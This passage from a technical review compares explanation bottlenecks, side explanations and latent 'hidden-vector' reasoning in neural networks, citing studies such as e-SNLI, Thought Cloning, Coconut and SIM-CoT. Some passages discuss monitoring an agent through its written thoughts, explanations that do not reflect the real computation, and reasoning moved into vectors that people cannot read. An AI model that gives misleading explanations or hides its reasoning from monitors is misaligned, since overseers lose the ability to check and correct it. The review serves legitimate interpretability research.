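The result also required a great deal of human knowledge. Mylonas and Spyropoulos chose the roles and the connections between neighbours, and they gave the network the outcome of each comparison so that it didn't have to learn which of two numbers was larger. Insertion sort already sorts perfectly, as they point out, so the practical value is in learning how to make a network follow a known procedure. They describe an earlier model by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova that also uses named states and generalises perfectly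 on several graph algorithms.

### What separates helpful targets from harmful ones

How useful a hint is depends partly on how much the network can learn from the final label alone. Suppose the answer depends on two independent steps, A and B, each of which is "yes" half the time. If the answer is "yes" only when both steps are, A matches the answer 75% of the time, so the network can start learning A before it has learned anything about B. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of the steps is, A matches it only 50% of the time, and learning A alone does not improve the network's accuracy.

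The pentomino and parity tasks are close to the second case, which is why labelling the intermediate steps helped so much. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that other tasks with many steps can be learned without such labels. It proves that gradient descent, training one layer at a time, can learn some functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. The key condition is that the final label correlates with the results of the intermediate steps.

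A target can also be accurate but unrelated to the answer, and such a target does far more damage in a bottleneck than as an extra training signal. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of a secret subset of 20 bits, but the intermediate labels give the parity of a different subset. Learning these labels as a side task wastes effort and leaves the original problem as hard as before. If the network must compute its answer from that other parity alone, its accuracy cannot exceed 50%, because the two parities are statistically independent.

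Insertion sort is a subtler case because its steps do lead to the right answer. They suit a network that can compare only neighbouring items, but they conflict with the easier solution available to a network that compares all the items at once. Someone who wants only a sorted list should probably let the network find its own method, but someone who needs to check each step may accept the slower procedure.

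A compromise is to use human steps as hints early in training, then relax them so that the network can depart from them if another route works better. In one set of experiments, Gülçehre and Bengio trained with a joint loss, as in a concept bottleneck model, giving the hints a weight of λ and the answers a weight of 1 − λ. They began with λ = 1, so that the network learned only from hints, and gradually lowered it to 0.1 over 10,000 updates. The network's loss on the answers fell faster than without hints. But a low weight on the hints encourages leakage, so this schedule is better for speeding up learning than for making the network's reasoning readable.

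## Requiring the explanation route versus teaching explanations alongside

Labels for the right steps can help a network learn, but the network's answer doesn't have to depend on those steps. A side explanation provides the same labels without that constraint. Three versions of a model are enough to separate the two effects, where *h* stands for hidden activations and *e* for the explanation:

- no explanation: x → h → y
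- side explanation: x → h, then h → y and h → e
- forced route: x → e → y

The gain from teaching explanations alongside the task is the accuracy of a model trained that way minus the accuracy of a model trained without explanations. The effect of requiring the explanation route is the accuracy of a model that must predict through its explanations minus the accuracy of the model that only learns them alongside. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, teaching explanations alongside cut the error by 1.3 percentage points, and requiring the explanation route raised it by at least 3.7 percentage points.

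The experiments with written explanations date from 2017 to 2024. Many used small networks that learned to write from scratch, and the largest model trained had about two billion parameters, so these experiments are better evidence about mechanisms than about the size of either effect in current systems.

### Explaining before or after choosing a label

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared all three versions on a task about pairs of sentences. The network must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed, the label is "contradiction". Crowdworkers wrote explanations for the labels in an existing set of 570,000 pairs. For this pair, the explanation was that holding a stick means using one's hands.

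The network without explanations turned each sentence into a vector, classified the pair from the two vectors, and scored 84.0%. Accuracy was again 84.0% when an extra network learned to write the explanation from the same vectors. In a third version, one network wrote an explanation and a second network predicted the label from that explanation, without access to the sentences. Accuracy was 81.6%, or 81.7% when the first network could attend to individual words. On this task, learning to write explanations alongside the label did not improve accuracy, and predicting the label from the explanation alone lowered it by a little over two points.

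Given explanations written by people, the second network got 96.8% of the labels right, so most of the errors came from the first network, which wrote the explanations. Camburu and colleagues trained the two networks separately, so the first never learned which of its mistakes would change the label. They also chose settings by label accuracy for the version that learned explanations alongside labels, but by how well it predicted the explanations for the version that had to use them. Some of the two-point loss in accuracy may therefore come from these choices.

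The side explanations did affect what the network learned about sentences in general. When Camburu and colleagues reused its sentence vectors on ten other language tasks, they did significantly better than the original network's on four tasks and worse on one. A control network that learned to rewrite the two input sentences instead of explaining the label did worse on six tasks and better on two, so the content of the explanations must have mattered, not just the practice at writing.

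### Describing a new concept from a few examples

Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017), in *Learning with Latent Language*, argued for requiring the explanation route. Their learner sees four images that share a concept, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and must decide whether a fifth image fits. The 9,000 training concepts come with descriptions, but the new concepts in the test do not.

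The system has two parts. A proposer learns to write descriptions of a set of images, and an interpreter *f* learns to judge whether an image matches a description *w*. For a new concept, the proposer writes several candidates, and the system keeps the one that best fits the examples:

w\* = the candidate w with the lowest Σ_j L(f(x_j; w), y_j)

The interpreter then classifies the fifth image using only that image and *w*\*. Andreas and colleagues compared this model with a network that matches the fifth image directly against the average of the four examples, and with a version of that network trained to predict descriptions as a side task.

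The same comparison also covered string editing, where the learner sees five words, each before and after one hidden change, such as replacing a certain letter, and must apply that change to a sixth. In both tasks, requiring the learner to go through an explanation worked best, and teaching explanations as a side task did not help.

*Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification* (Mu, Liang and Goodman, 2019) identified a flaw in that side-task comparison. The network used one encoder for the example images and another for the image to be judged. Only the first learned from descriptions, and the second overfitted. Mu and colleagues instead used a single encoder for both and trained it to classify images and predict descriptions at the same time.

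They repeated the shape task with four times as many test concepts. They also added a bird task, in which the network sees one photograph of each of five unfamiliar species and must identify which of the five appears in another photograph. The network trained on 100 other species, with 20 descriptions each.

| Task | No language | Side explanation | Forced route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, Andreas and colleagues | 64% | 64% | 70% |
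| String editing, Andreas and colleagues | 62% | 59% | 76% |
| Shapes, Mu and colleagues | 60.6% | 67.3% | 66.6% |
| Birds, Mu and colleagues | 58.0% | 61.2% | 54.0% |

With the repaired side task, the forced route no longer had a clear advantage on shapes. The remaining difference of 0.7 points is within the margin of error of about one point for each figure. On the birds, the forced route did seven points worse than the side explanation and four points worse than using no language.

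The forced system did worse because it generated poor bird descriptions. Some named the wrong colours, and others were not proper sentences. Mu and colleagues varied the number of descriptions per species from 1 to 60. The side version benefited from very few and gained little beyond 20, whereas the forced version needed many more to get close to the network without language. This looks like estimation error in the captioner, which has to learn to describe birds from a small sample. A captioner that has already learned the language should do better, as LLaVA did when it replaced BLIP in Explanation Bottleneck Models.

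The forced route's advantage in string editing is harder to dismiss, because it led the network without language by 14 points and Mu and colleagues tested only images. Andreas and colleagues also varied the number of descriptions the proposer wrote. With a single description, the system got 66% of the validation problems right, the same as the network without language. With 100 candidates to choose from, it got 80%. So the benefit came from checking many written rules against the five examples and discarding those that failed.

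One of their baselines searched over vectors in the same way, fitting a vector of 128 numbers to each new task's examples, and scored 50% on the test problems. Five examples are too few to determine 128 numbers, and many vectors that fit them encode no sensible rule. Descriptions that people might write form a much smaller set, in which a rule that fits five examples is more likely to fit the sixth. Dziugaite and colleagues' theory predicts this reduction in estimation error for a smaller set of models.

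How to interpret the string-editing results also depends on whether "harder to learn" means slower learning or worse final performance. The side-task network converged considerably faster than all the others, but its final performance was slightly worse than that of the network without language.

### Agents that fail without explanations

Side explanations had a much larger effect in Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulated rooms containing four objects. One object is the odd one out because it has a feature, such as its colour, that no other object shares. Every other feature appears on at least two objects. The agent is rewarded for choosing the odd one out. To find it, the agent has to compare all four objects in every respect, and the reward doesn't indicate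 which comparison it got wrong.

During training, a program generated two kinds of short explanations. Some described the relevant properties of the object in front of the agent, and others came after a choice and gave the reason it was right or wrong. The agent learned to predict this text from its internal state, but it never used the text as an input to its decisions and received no explanations at test time. Agents trained to predict explanations solved the task over 90% of the time in both 2D and 3D versions. Agents trained without explanations learned only part of the 2D task and stayed near chance in 3D.

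Both groups also learned to reconstruct the images they saw, which supplies far more information than a sentence does, but reconstruction alone wasn't enough. In the flat version, agents without explanations tended to fixate on position and colour, which are easy to detect, so they succeeded only when one of these mattered. Explanations that described objects in the room regardless of the agent's behaviour helped less than ones tied to that behaviour, and explanations taken from unrelated situations didn't help at all.

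In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues made the target object unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any of the three. They then tested the agents in rooms where each feature matched a different object. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, even though all three had predicted reward equally well in training.

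Lampinen and colleagues also tried giving the agent explanations as input, which did not help. The agent could ignore the text and act on what it saw, so this result is not evidence that forcing decisions through explanations fails. None of the experiments required every decision to pass through an explanation. The researchers caution that strictly following simple explanations could do harm in domains too complex for such explanations, and they suggest that teaching explanations as a side task is less risky there.

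### Rationales placed after the answer

Language models allow an especially simple comparison because researchers can put the same explanation before or after the answer. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) had a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write explanations for multiple-choice questions from three datasets that test common sense and elementary science. They then trained three smaller models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on the answers and explanations.

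A model trained to write a rationale before its answer also has to write one at test time, and its answer can depend on that rationale. This requires the explanation route but leaves a bypass, since the model can still read the question. A model trained to write the answer first can stop after the answer, so the rationale can affect the answer only through its effect on the weights during training.

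Without rationales, accuracy averaged 64.9% over the nine combinations of model and question collection. The corresponding averages with rationales were:

| Rationale used in training | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In normal order | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| With its words shuffled | 32.7% | 72.0% |

Placing the rationale after the answer was better than placing it before in all nine combinations. It gained eight points over plain training, compared with about five when the rationale came first. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a model that writes its rationale first must learn to write coherent rationales as well as to answer correctly. Shuffling the words of the rationale makes it nearly impossible to learn to write, since nothing determines which word comes next, and the answer then follows incoherent text.

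The bottom right figure is the surprising one, because scrambling the rationales should have removed most of their benefit if the smaller models had been learning a line of argument. Wadhwa and colleagues also kept only the 15 tokens in each rationale that most influenced the answer, out of 36 on average. Accuracy was about 74%, even when they shuffled those tokens too. Replacing the rationale with 15 words similar in meaning to the answer brought accuracy back down to about 65%. The models benefited from a list of words linking the question to its answer, which makes the rationale more like a detailed label than a set of steps.

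That conclusion may hold only for questions like these, which a model can often answer from one or two facts. Word order did matter for the bird descriptions in the study by Mu and colleagues, though not for the shapes. In a long calculation, the text before the answer supplies a training signal and also lets the model use each written result in the next step. Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether extra computation alone helps by putting meaningless tokens before GPT-2's answer. Up to about 11 tokens improved accuracy, but no number of them did as well as real rationales.

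### Where a forced route did well

The forced route's better results come from tasks where an agent carries out a long plan. Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, recorded 5,392 strategy games in which two people shared control of one side. An instructor wrote orders such as "build 3 dragons", and an executor carried them out by moving individual units. The researchers trained one network to imitate each role, and the instructor network sent written orders to the executor network.

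Their baseline imitated the executor's moves without any instructions. They then had each version of the combined system play against that baseline. The versions differed in how the executor network read the orders.

| How the executor reads an order | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders (baseline against itself) | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| One arbitrary code per order | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
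| Words, ignoring their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| Words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

The second row helps to separate the effect of planning from that of language. With arbitrary codes, "build 3 dragons" and "build 2 dragons" have nothing in common, so the executor has to learn each from scratch. Splitting the work into orders and moves still raised the share of wins by 8.4 percentage points, and reading the orders as language added another 8.3. The best instructor chose from the 500 most common human orders. With only 50 to choose from, the system won 47.8% of games, so a larger vocabulary between the two networks made a large difference.

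In Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, an agent moves around a maze of nine rooms and carries out missions such as putting a key next to a blue ball. One network writes a thought at every step, such as "open red door to explore", and a second chooses the action given that thought. A hand-coded program solved a million mazes, and Hu and Clune translated its internal state at each step into a sentence. The training loss adds the error in the thoughts to the error in the actions:

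L = Σ_t [−α·log p(thought_t) − log p(action_t | thought_t)]

Both probabilities also depend on the mission and on what the agent has seen so far, which the formula leaves out. Hu and Clune set α to 2.

The agent learned faster than one that imitated only the actions, and it was still ahead when training ended. The action-only agent reportedly needed orders of magnitude more training to reach the level that the first agent reached early on. Part of that gap may come from the learning rate, which for the action-only agent followed earlier work and was a tenth of the first agent's peak rate.

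A second, fairer control had the same two networks and optimiser settings but no labels for the thoughts, so the first network passed on whatever numbers helped the second. This agent also did substantially worse at every stage of training tested. An imitator with twice as much data didn't catch up either.

The agent that wrote thoughts had a larger lead the further the test was from the training data. Solutions in the training mazes took 84 steps on average, and Hu and Clune tested both agents on mazes that needed up to several hundred, and on missions with more parts than nearly all those in training. When they gave the thought-writing agent the solver's thoughts instead of its own, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest mazes. As in the sentence-pair task, most of the failures came from writing the text rather than using it.

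These two studies show that human-readable plans help, but not that the benefit comes from requiring the agent to use them when it acts. Neither study includes an agent that learns to predict the orders or thoughts as a side task and acts without using them. The unlabelled control in *Thought Cloning* keeps the explanation route but removes the labels, so its failure is evidence that the labels help. In both designs, the network that acts also receives observations of the game or maze directly, so it can bypass the plans.

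Requiring the explanation route also created a training problem. Hu and Clune at first gave the second network only correct thoughts during training, so the agent never practised recovering from a wrong one. At test time it sometimes had a wrong thought and repeated it until time ran out. Switching abruptly to the agent's own thoughts during training made it write nonsense such as "pickup door door". Gradually replacing the correct thoughts with its own solved the problem.

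### When subgoals are worth forcing

One plausible reason a forced route would do better in the maze than on pairs of sentences is that missions reuse the same subgoals. Suppose every mission consists of three subgoals in a row, drawn from a list of 50. There are 50³ = 125,000 possible missions, so 10,000 training missions cover at most 8% of them. But those training missions contain 30,000 subgoals, or about 600 examples of each one on the list.

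A network that chooses actions from the current subgoal and the current view can use all 600 examples to learn how to open a red door. It can then open one in a mission that never appeared in training, because the subgoal and the view are both familiar. Only the planner has to handle the unfamiliar combination. This would explain why the lead in *Thought Cloning* grew with mission difficulty, and why near-perfect performance was possible once someone else did the planning.

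A side explanation gives weaker protection against shortcuts. The hidden layer learns to represent the subgoal, but the layers that choose the action still receive everything else in *h*, including details of the mission. If certain missions in the training data always call for turning left, the network can learn that shortcut and use it when it should follow the subgoal. A strict bottleneck makes this impossible, and a route with a bypass channel discourages it to the extent that the text is easier to use than the bypass.

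The division has to leave the executor with enough information, though. The best way to open a door may depend on what the agent is carrying or where it needs to go next, and an executor that receives only "open red door" can't take this into account. The result is the same kind of approximation error that incomplete concept lists produce. Letting the executor see the game or the maze reduces this error but weakens the guarantee that the text explains the action.

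Language can also make exploration more efficient. In each task of a treasure hunt designed by Andreas and colleagues, the treasure lies at a fixed distance and direction from a landmark, but the agent isn't told the landmark, distance or direction. An agent that moves at random rarely does anything useful. Their agent wrote 100 descriptions of places where the treasure might be, so that each attempt was at least a purposeful search. It followed each description for about ten attempts and kept the one that earned the most reward. After that, its reward rose quickly above that of agents that started from scratch or used a learned vector for each task.

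The explanations in *e-SNLI* are much less reusable. The explanation that holding a stick occupies the hands settles how the sentences in one pair are related, but it helps with few other pairs. A system that must write such explanations therefore faces the difficulty of writing them and benefits little from repetition.

### A side explanation may not be the reason

The drawback of teaching explanations alongside answers is that an explanation need not match the computation that produced the answer. Training rewards the network for answering correctly and for writing explanations like those people wrote, but doesn't penalise it for reaching the answer one way and describing another.

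In the side version of *e-SNLI*, the part that writes explanations receives the label the classifier has already chosen and learns to justify it. Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations by hand for the first 100 test pairs. The label was right for 80 pairs, and 35% of the explanations for those 80 were correct. For the two forced versions, 50% and 64% of the first 100 explanations were correct. The versions' settings were chosen in different ways, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

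The mismatch was far greater on text from other genres. Without further training, the side version chose the right label for 57% of the pairs in MultiNLI, a more varied collection, which was as good as the network without explanations. In the graded sample, only 2% of the explanations that accompanied correct labels were themselves correct, so the explanations did not describe how the network got those labels. Wadhwa and colleagues found similar evidence with shuffled rationales, which improved answers nearly as much as coherent ones.

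An explanation taught alongside the task can still influence how a network decides. In one case, agents came to rely on the one feature their explanations mentioned. Lampinen and colleagues had to build rooms that separated the features and watch what the agents chose, because reading the explanations would not have been enough to establish this.

When an agent must act through its explanation, a person can use the text to control it. Hu and Clune declared certain behaviours unsafe after training, such as touching anything red, and halted the agent whenever its thoughts indicated that it was about to do one of them. This prevented almost all of the unsafe behaviour without changing the weights. Someone monitoring an explanation produced alongside the action could also halt an agent, provided the explanation predicted what it would do. Hu and Clune also redirected their agent by replacing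 its thoughts, which works only if the agent's actions depend on them. Their agent had learned from a solver whose stated plan was always its real one, so the test doesn't show what would happen with systems that have something to gain from a misleading thought.

Even when a network must answer through an explanation, the explanation can hide the reason for the answer. The crowdworkers who explained the sentence pairs knew the label before they wrote, and their phrasing often gave it away. Explanations of the form "just because … doesn't mean …" usually went with pairs where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the explanations that were little more than templates, about 11% of the total, but the second network could still recover nearly all the labels from the text alone. A network trained to write explanations from this data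 could determine the label first and leak it through the choice of phrase. One way to check would be to keep the phrasing of an explanation, change the facts in it, and see whether the predicted label changes.

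## Written reasoning compared with reasoning in hidden vectors

When a language model writes out a chain of thought before answering, it has something like an explanation bottleneck between successive passes, because a person can read every token the network outputs and then takes back as input. Some researchers want to remove this bottleneck by passing on hidden vectors instead of words, an approach called latent reasoning. Their experiments come close to directly testing whether having to use words makes reasoning harder to learn.

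### What the words do and don't block

Written reasoning is an imperfect example of a bottleneck because the model can still attend to its hidden states from earlier positions. At each layer, it can use what the layer below computed for every token so far, including those in the question. A lot of information can therefore bypass the written text, and most of the information behind an answer may never appear there.

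However, the bypass carries information only to higher layers. Suppose layer 19 computes an intermediate result. At later positions, layers 20 and above can use it, but layers 1 to 19 cannot. To make the result available to those lower layers, the model has to write something down. If a model has 40 layers, a calculation that needs 100 layers in a row must pass through at least two tokens. The text is therefore a strict bottleneck for long chains of dependent steps, but not for information in general.

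*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, collects evidence that some models' hidden states indicate whether an answer will be correct before the written reasoning reaches it. These models can stop early with little or no loss of accuracy, which shows that part of the text is unnecessary on those tasks. A model may still need text when a calculation has more steps than the network has layers.

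A model that writes out its reasoning makes more forward passes than one that answers directly, so comparing the two cannot show how much the words themselves hinder the model. A fairer comparison is with a model that makes the same number of passes but carries vectors instead of words from one pass to the next.

### How much each channel can carry

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A hidden vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers occupies 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Both figures are upper limits, but advocates of latent reasoning often begin their argument with this contrast.

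A token usually carries much less than 16.6 bits, because the words before it make it predictable. A token that the model had a 90% chance of writing carries only 0.15 bits.

The figure for the vector is inflated for a different reason. Two vectors that differ only in their last few bits have almost the same effect on the next layer, so the difference carries no usable information. One can treat the variation that later layers cannot distinguish as noise. If the noise is Gaussian and independent for each number, a standard formula gives the capacity:

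bits per number = ½·log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance)

| Typical size of the noise | Bits per number | Bits per 4,096-number vector |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the signal | 3.3 | about 13,600 |
| Equal to the signal | 0.5 | 2,048 |
| Ten times the signal | 0.007 | 29 |

The true noise level is unknown and probably varies between models. Numbers in a hidden vector also tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the total further.

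*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured how much text a language model can recover from vectors placed in its input. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers could in theory store about 1,931 tokens. In one test, Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 tokens per vector. Even if every token carried the maximum number of bits, that would be less than a quarter of each vector's theoretical capacity.

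A vector can still hold far more than one token. However, the researchers trained the vectors specifically to make the model reproduce the text, so the result shows what a model can read from a vector, but not what it would learn to store in one while reasoning.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known method, Coconut. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a compact description of this family of methods, which in slightly simplified notation is:

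h_t = F(question, e_1, …, e_t), e_(t+1) = g(h_t)

Here *F* is the language model, *h_t* is its last hidden state, and *e_(t+1)* is the next input. An ordinary model turns *h_t* into probabilities, picks a token and uses that token's vector as *e_(t+1)*. In Coconut, *g* leaves the hidden state unchanged, so the next pass receives all the information in *h_t*. After a fixed number of these "continuous thoughts", the model goes back to generating text and gives its answer.

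No step in the chain involves choosing a word, so backpropagation can run through all of it without the noisy gradient estimators. Hao and colleagues still began by training the model on written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with continuous thoughts, later the first two, and so on until none remained. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a continuous thought has to help the model predict that text but doesn't have to encode the step it replaces.

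Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GSM8k contains school arithmetic problems. ProntoQA and ProsQA contain invented facts, for example that every grimpus is a rorpus, and the model has to answer a question by finding a chain of these facts. ProsQA has more misleading branches than ProntoQA. The last three rows of the table are variants that the researchers used to find out which parts of the method mattered.

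| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the gradual replacement | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Gradual removal of text, nothing in its place | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Gradual removal of text, blank "pause" tokens in its place | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

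Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning on arithmetic, though it generated about 8 tokens per problem instead of 25. On ProsQA it scored almost 20 points higher.

Hao and colleagues argue that hidden vectors did better because one vector can hold several possible next steps at once, which lets the model search many branches in parallel. In one example, when they made the model switch back to words after its first continuous thought, it gave the highest probability, 0.33, to a concept called "lempus". After the second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is on a different branch. A model that had written "lempus" would have committed to the wrong branch.

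A proof by Zhu and colleagues, described in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), supports this idea. The task is to determine whether one point in a network of *n* points can be reached from another. A two-layer transformer can do this in a number of steps proportional to *n* with continuous thoughts, compared with *n*² with written tokens.

But the last two rows of the table undermine the search explanation for ProsQA. A model with nothing in place of the removed text scored 95.5%, and one with blank pause tokens scored 96.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from training on written steps and then removing them. Hao and colleagues accept that computational capacity may not be the limit on performance in the two logic tasks. Probabilities spread over several branches are also weak evidence of search, because any model that is unsure of the next step will produce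 them.

On arithmetic, the vectors did help. Coconut scored ten points higher than the pause-token version, and accuracy rose steadily as the number of continuous thoughts per written step went from zero to one to two.

The variant without the gradual replacement reasons in hidden vectors, so it has no text bottleneck and no discrete choices to block the gradient, yet it did no better than answering directly. Removing the text bottleneck was therefore not enough to make reasoning learnable from answers alone. The model also needed to be trained on the steps, as the theorems on step-by-step supervision would suggest.

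### Why arithmetic favours words

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes written reasoning as highly certain, which suits exact calculation but makes it hard to keep several options open. According to the paper, latent reasoning can keep several options open but has trouble maintaining an exact value from one step to the next.

One likely reason is that picking a token removes small errors. Suppose a model works out 12 × 3 and its hidden state points mostly to "36" and slightly to "35". If it writes "36", the next pass receives the same input vector as it would after a perfect calculation. If it passes on the hidden state instead, the slight error toward "35" remains, and later steps can add more errors. Digital circuits resist noise in the same way, by restoring every signal to a clean 0 or 1.

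Discarding information therefore helps when each step produces a definite value. It does more harm when the model has not yet determined which option is right but must choose one to write the next token.

Written reasoning is also more practical to train. When the written steps are known in advance, a transformer can process the whole chain in parallel, because every input is already available. A continuous thought doesn't exist until the previous pass has finished. Coconut therefore needs *n* + 1 passes in sequence to train on *n* thoughts, and Butt and colleagues note that its chains had at most six thoughts. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) puts the penalty for backpropagating through such a chain at about tenfold for ten steps. Its method avoids this by training the hidden states on written steps. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it was more accurate than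 the other latent methods tested and faster than written reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning with blended tokens

A later group of methods doesn't replace the token with a raw hidden state. It uses a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities:

e = Σ_k p(k)·e(k)

Here *p(k)* is the probability of token *k*, and *e(k)* is the model's input vector for that token. If "left" has a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the next pass receives 0.6 times the vector for "left" plus 0.4 times the vector for "right". This is close to the Gumbel-softmax blend without the random numbers.

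Leaving out the random numbers causes a problem for reinforcement learning, which has to try different chains and reward the better ones. As *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out, a blend is fully determined by the text before it, so the model would produce the same chain every time. Butt and colleagues solved this by adding Gaussian noise to each blend. The noisy input ẽ then has a probability that is easy to calculate:

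log π(ẽ) = −‖ẽ − e‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Here σ is the size of the noise, set to about a third of the typical size of a token's vector. With this formula, the score-function estimator works as it does for words. The model doesn't need examples of written reasoning to copy, and its chains can run to hundreds of steps.

The researchers trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Each model had three versions. One used ordinary tokens, a "soft" version used noisy blends of tokens, and a "fuzzy" version used blends that were each practically a single token plus noise. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy with one answer per problem, and the second is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. All the models wrote ordinary tokens during these tests.

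| Model, training set and test | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Fuzzy | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, GSM8K, tested on GSM8K | 71.4 / 96.8 | 75.9 / 94.1 | 76.7 / 97.4 | 77.2 / 97.9 |
| Llama 3B, MATH, tested on MATH-500 | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH, tested on MATH-500 | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K, tested on MATH-500 | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |

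Butt and colleagues conclude that the methods are about equally good with one attempt and that soft and fuzzy training are better with 32. The first conclusion is too favorable to soft training, which scored more than four points below ordinary training on MATH-500 for both of the 3B models trained on MATH. The advantage with 32 attempts is real, but it comes partly from ordinary training making the model worse. Before any training on MATH, Llama 3B solved 82.0% of MATH-500 problems in 32 attempts. Soft training barely changed that figure, while ordinary training lowered it.

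The same caution applies to the 8B model. Training it on easy problems with ordinary tokens more than halved its accuracy on hard problems. With soft or fuzzy training, its single-answer accuracy did not change, and its score with 32 attempts rose by about four points.

Two results suggest that the benefit did not come from reasoning in blends of tokens instead of words. Fuzzy training, which hardly blends tokens, did about as well as soft training, so the noise may matter more than the blending. And with every kind of training, including training on blends, the models generally did best when they wrote ordinary tokens at test time.

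*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) also uses mixtures mainly to widen exploration during training, then switches to ordinary tokens when the model is in use. Butt and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues in which models given mixtures relied mostly on the single most probable token. According to the title of *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a version with Gumbel noise surpasses ordinary reinforcement learning, but the paper also describes a "collapse" in which reasoning degrades or repeats itself when the model receives unfamiliar mixtures.

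### Using written steps to train hidden ones

Coconut's dependence on written steps suggested using such steps to give the hidden vectors more help. In *SIM-CoT*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) started from a failure they observed when they gave Coconut more continuous thoughts. Accuracy on arithmetic generally improved from one thought to four, but with five, training became unstable and accuracy fell as low as 12.5%.

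Wei and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse by checking which tokens each vector most resembled. In a healthy model, the vectors resembled tokens for both numbers and operators, such as plus and minus. In a collapsed model, they resembled mostly numbers, so the information about which operations to perform had been lost. The vectors had also become nearly identical and had drifted away from the region of ordinary token vectors. Wei and colleagues blame the lack of any signal for which step each vector should represent.

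Their method supplies that signal with a second language model, the decoder. For each hidden vector *z_k*, the decoder sees only that vector and has to write the *k*-th step of a correct solution, such as "12 × 3 = 36". The total loss combines the decoder's errors with the errors in the answer:

L = λ_step·Σ_k [−log p(step_k | z_k)] + λ_lm·[−log p(answer | question, z_1, …, z_K)]

The decoder's errors pass back through *z_k* into the main model. The loss stays low only if each vector contains enough information to reconstruct its step, so the vectors can't all become the same. With the decoder, training stayed stable with eight hidden steps.

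Wei and colleagues applied their method to Coconut and to CODI, which trains a latent model to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy on the arithmetic test that matches the training data.

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% |
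| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 71.7% | 61.1% | 64.1% |

On GPT-2, adding SIM-CoT to Coconut raised accuracy from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly better than written steps. On the larger models, written steps were still more accurate, by 7.6 points at 8 billion parameters. At that size, the hidden-vector model did better on three other sets of arithmetic problems, averaging 65.2% against 62.6% for written steps. Most of that lead came from SVAMP, a set of simple variations on school problems.

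The larger models don't give a clean comparison between words and vectors. The 8B model generated about 27 tokens per problem when it wrote its steps, but only about 7 when it used vectors. Writing the steps took nearly four times as many passes, so some of the advantage of words may come from the extra computation. The 3B and 8B models also used fewer hidden steps than the 1B model, which could partly explain why the gap between words and vectors was larger for them.

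The written reasoning in this experiment is also unusual. GPT-4 generated the training problems, and the solutions contain only equations. Each equation already states a step briefly and exactly, so a hidden vector has little unnecessary text to compress. Hidden vectors might have more of an advantage over the ordinary prose that most language models write.

SIM-CoT uses the text only during training. The decoder is then removed, so the model answers questions as fast as other latent methods. Anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning can reattach the decoder and translate each vector into an equation. But the answer depends on the vector, not the translation, and the vector might contain information that the decoder never learned to translate.

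The gains therefore support the view that human descriptions help learning, but not the view that a model should have to reason through them. The written steps served as hints, and GPT-2 could stop using them without losing accuracy. The larger models were less accurate on familiar problems when they stopped using them.

### DeepSeek's experiment with readable reasoning

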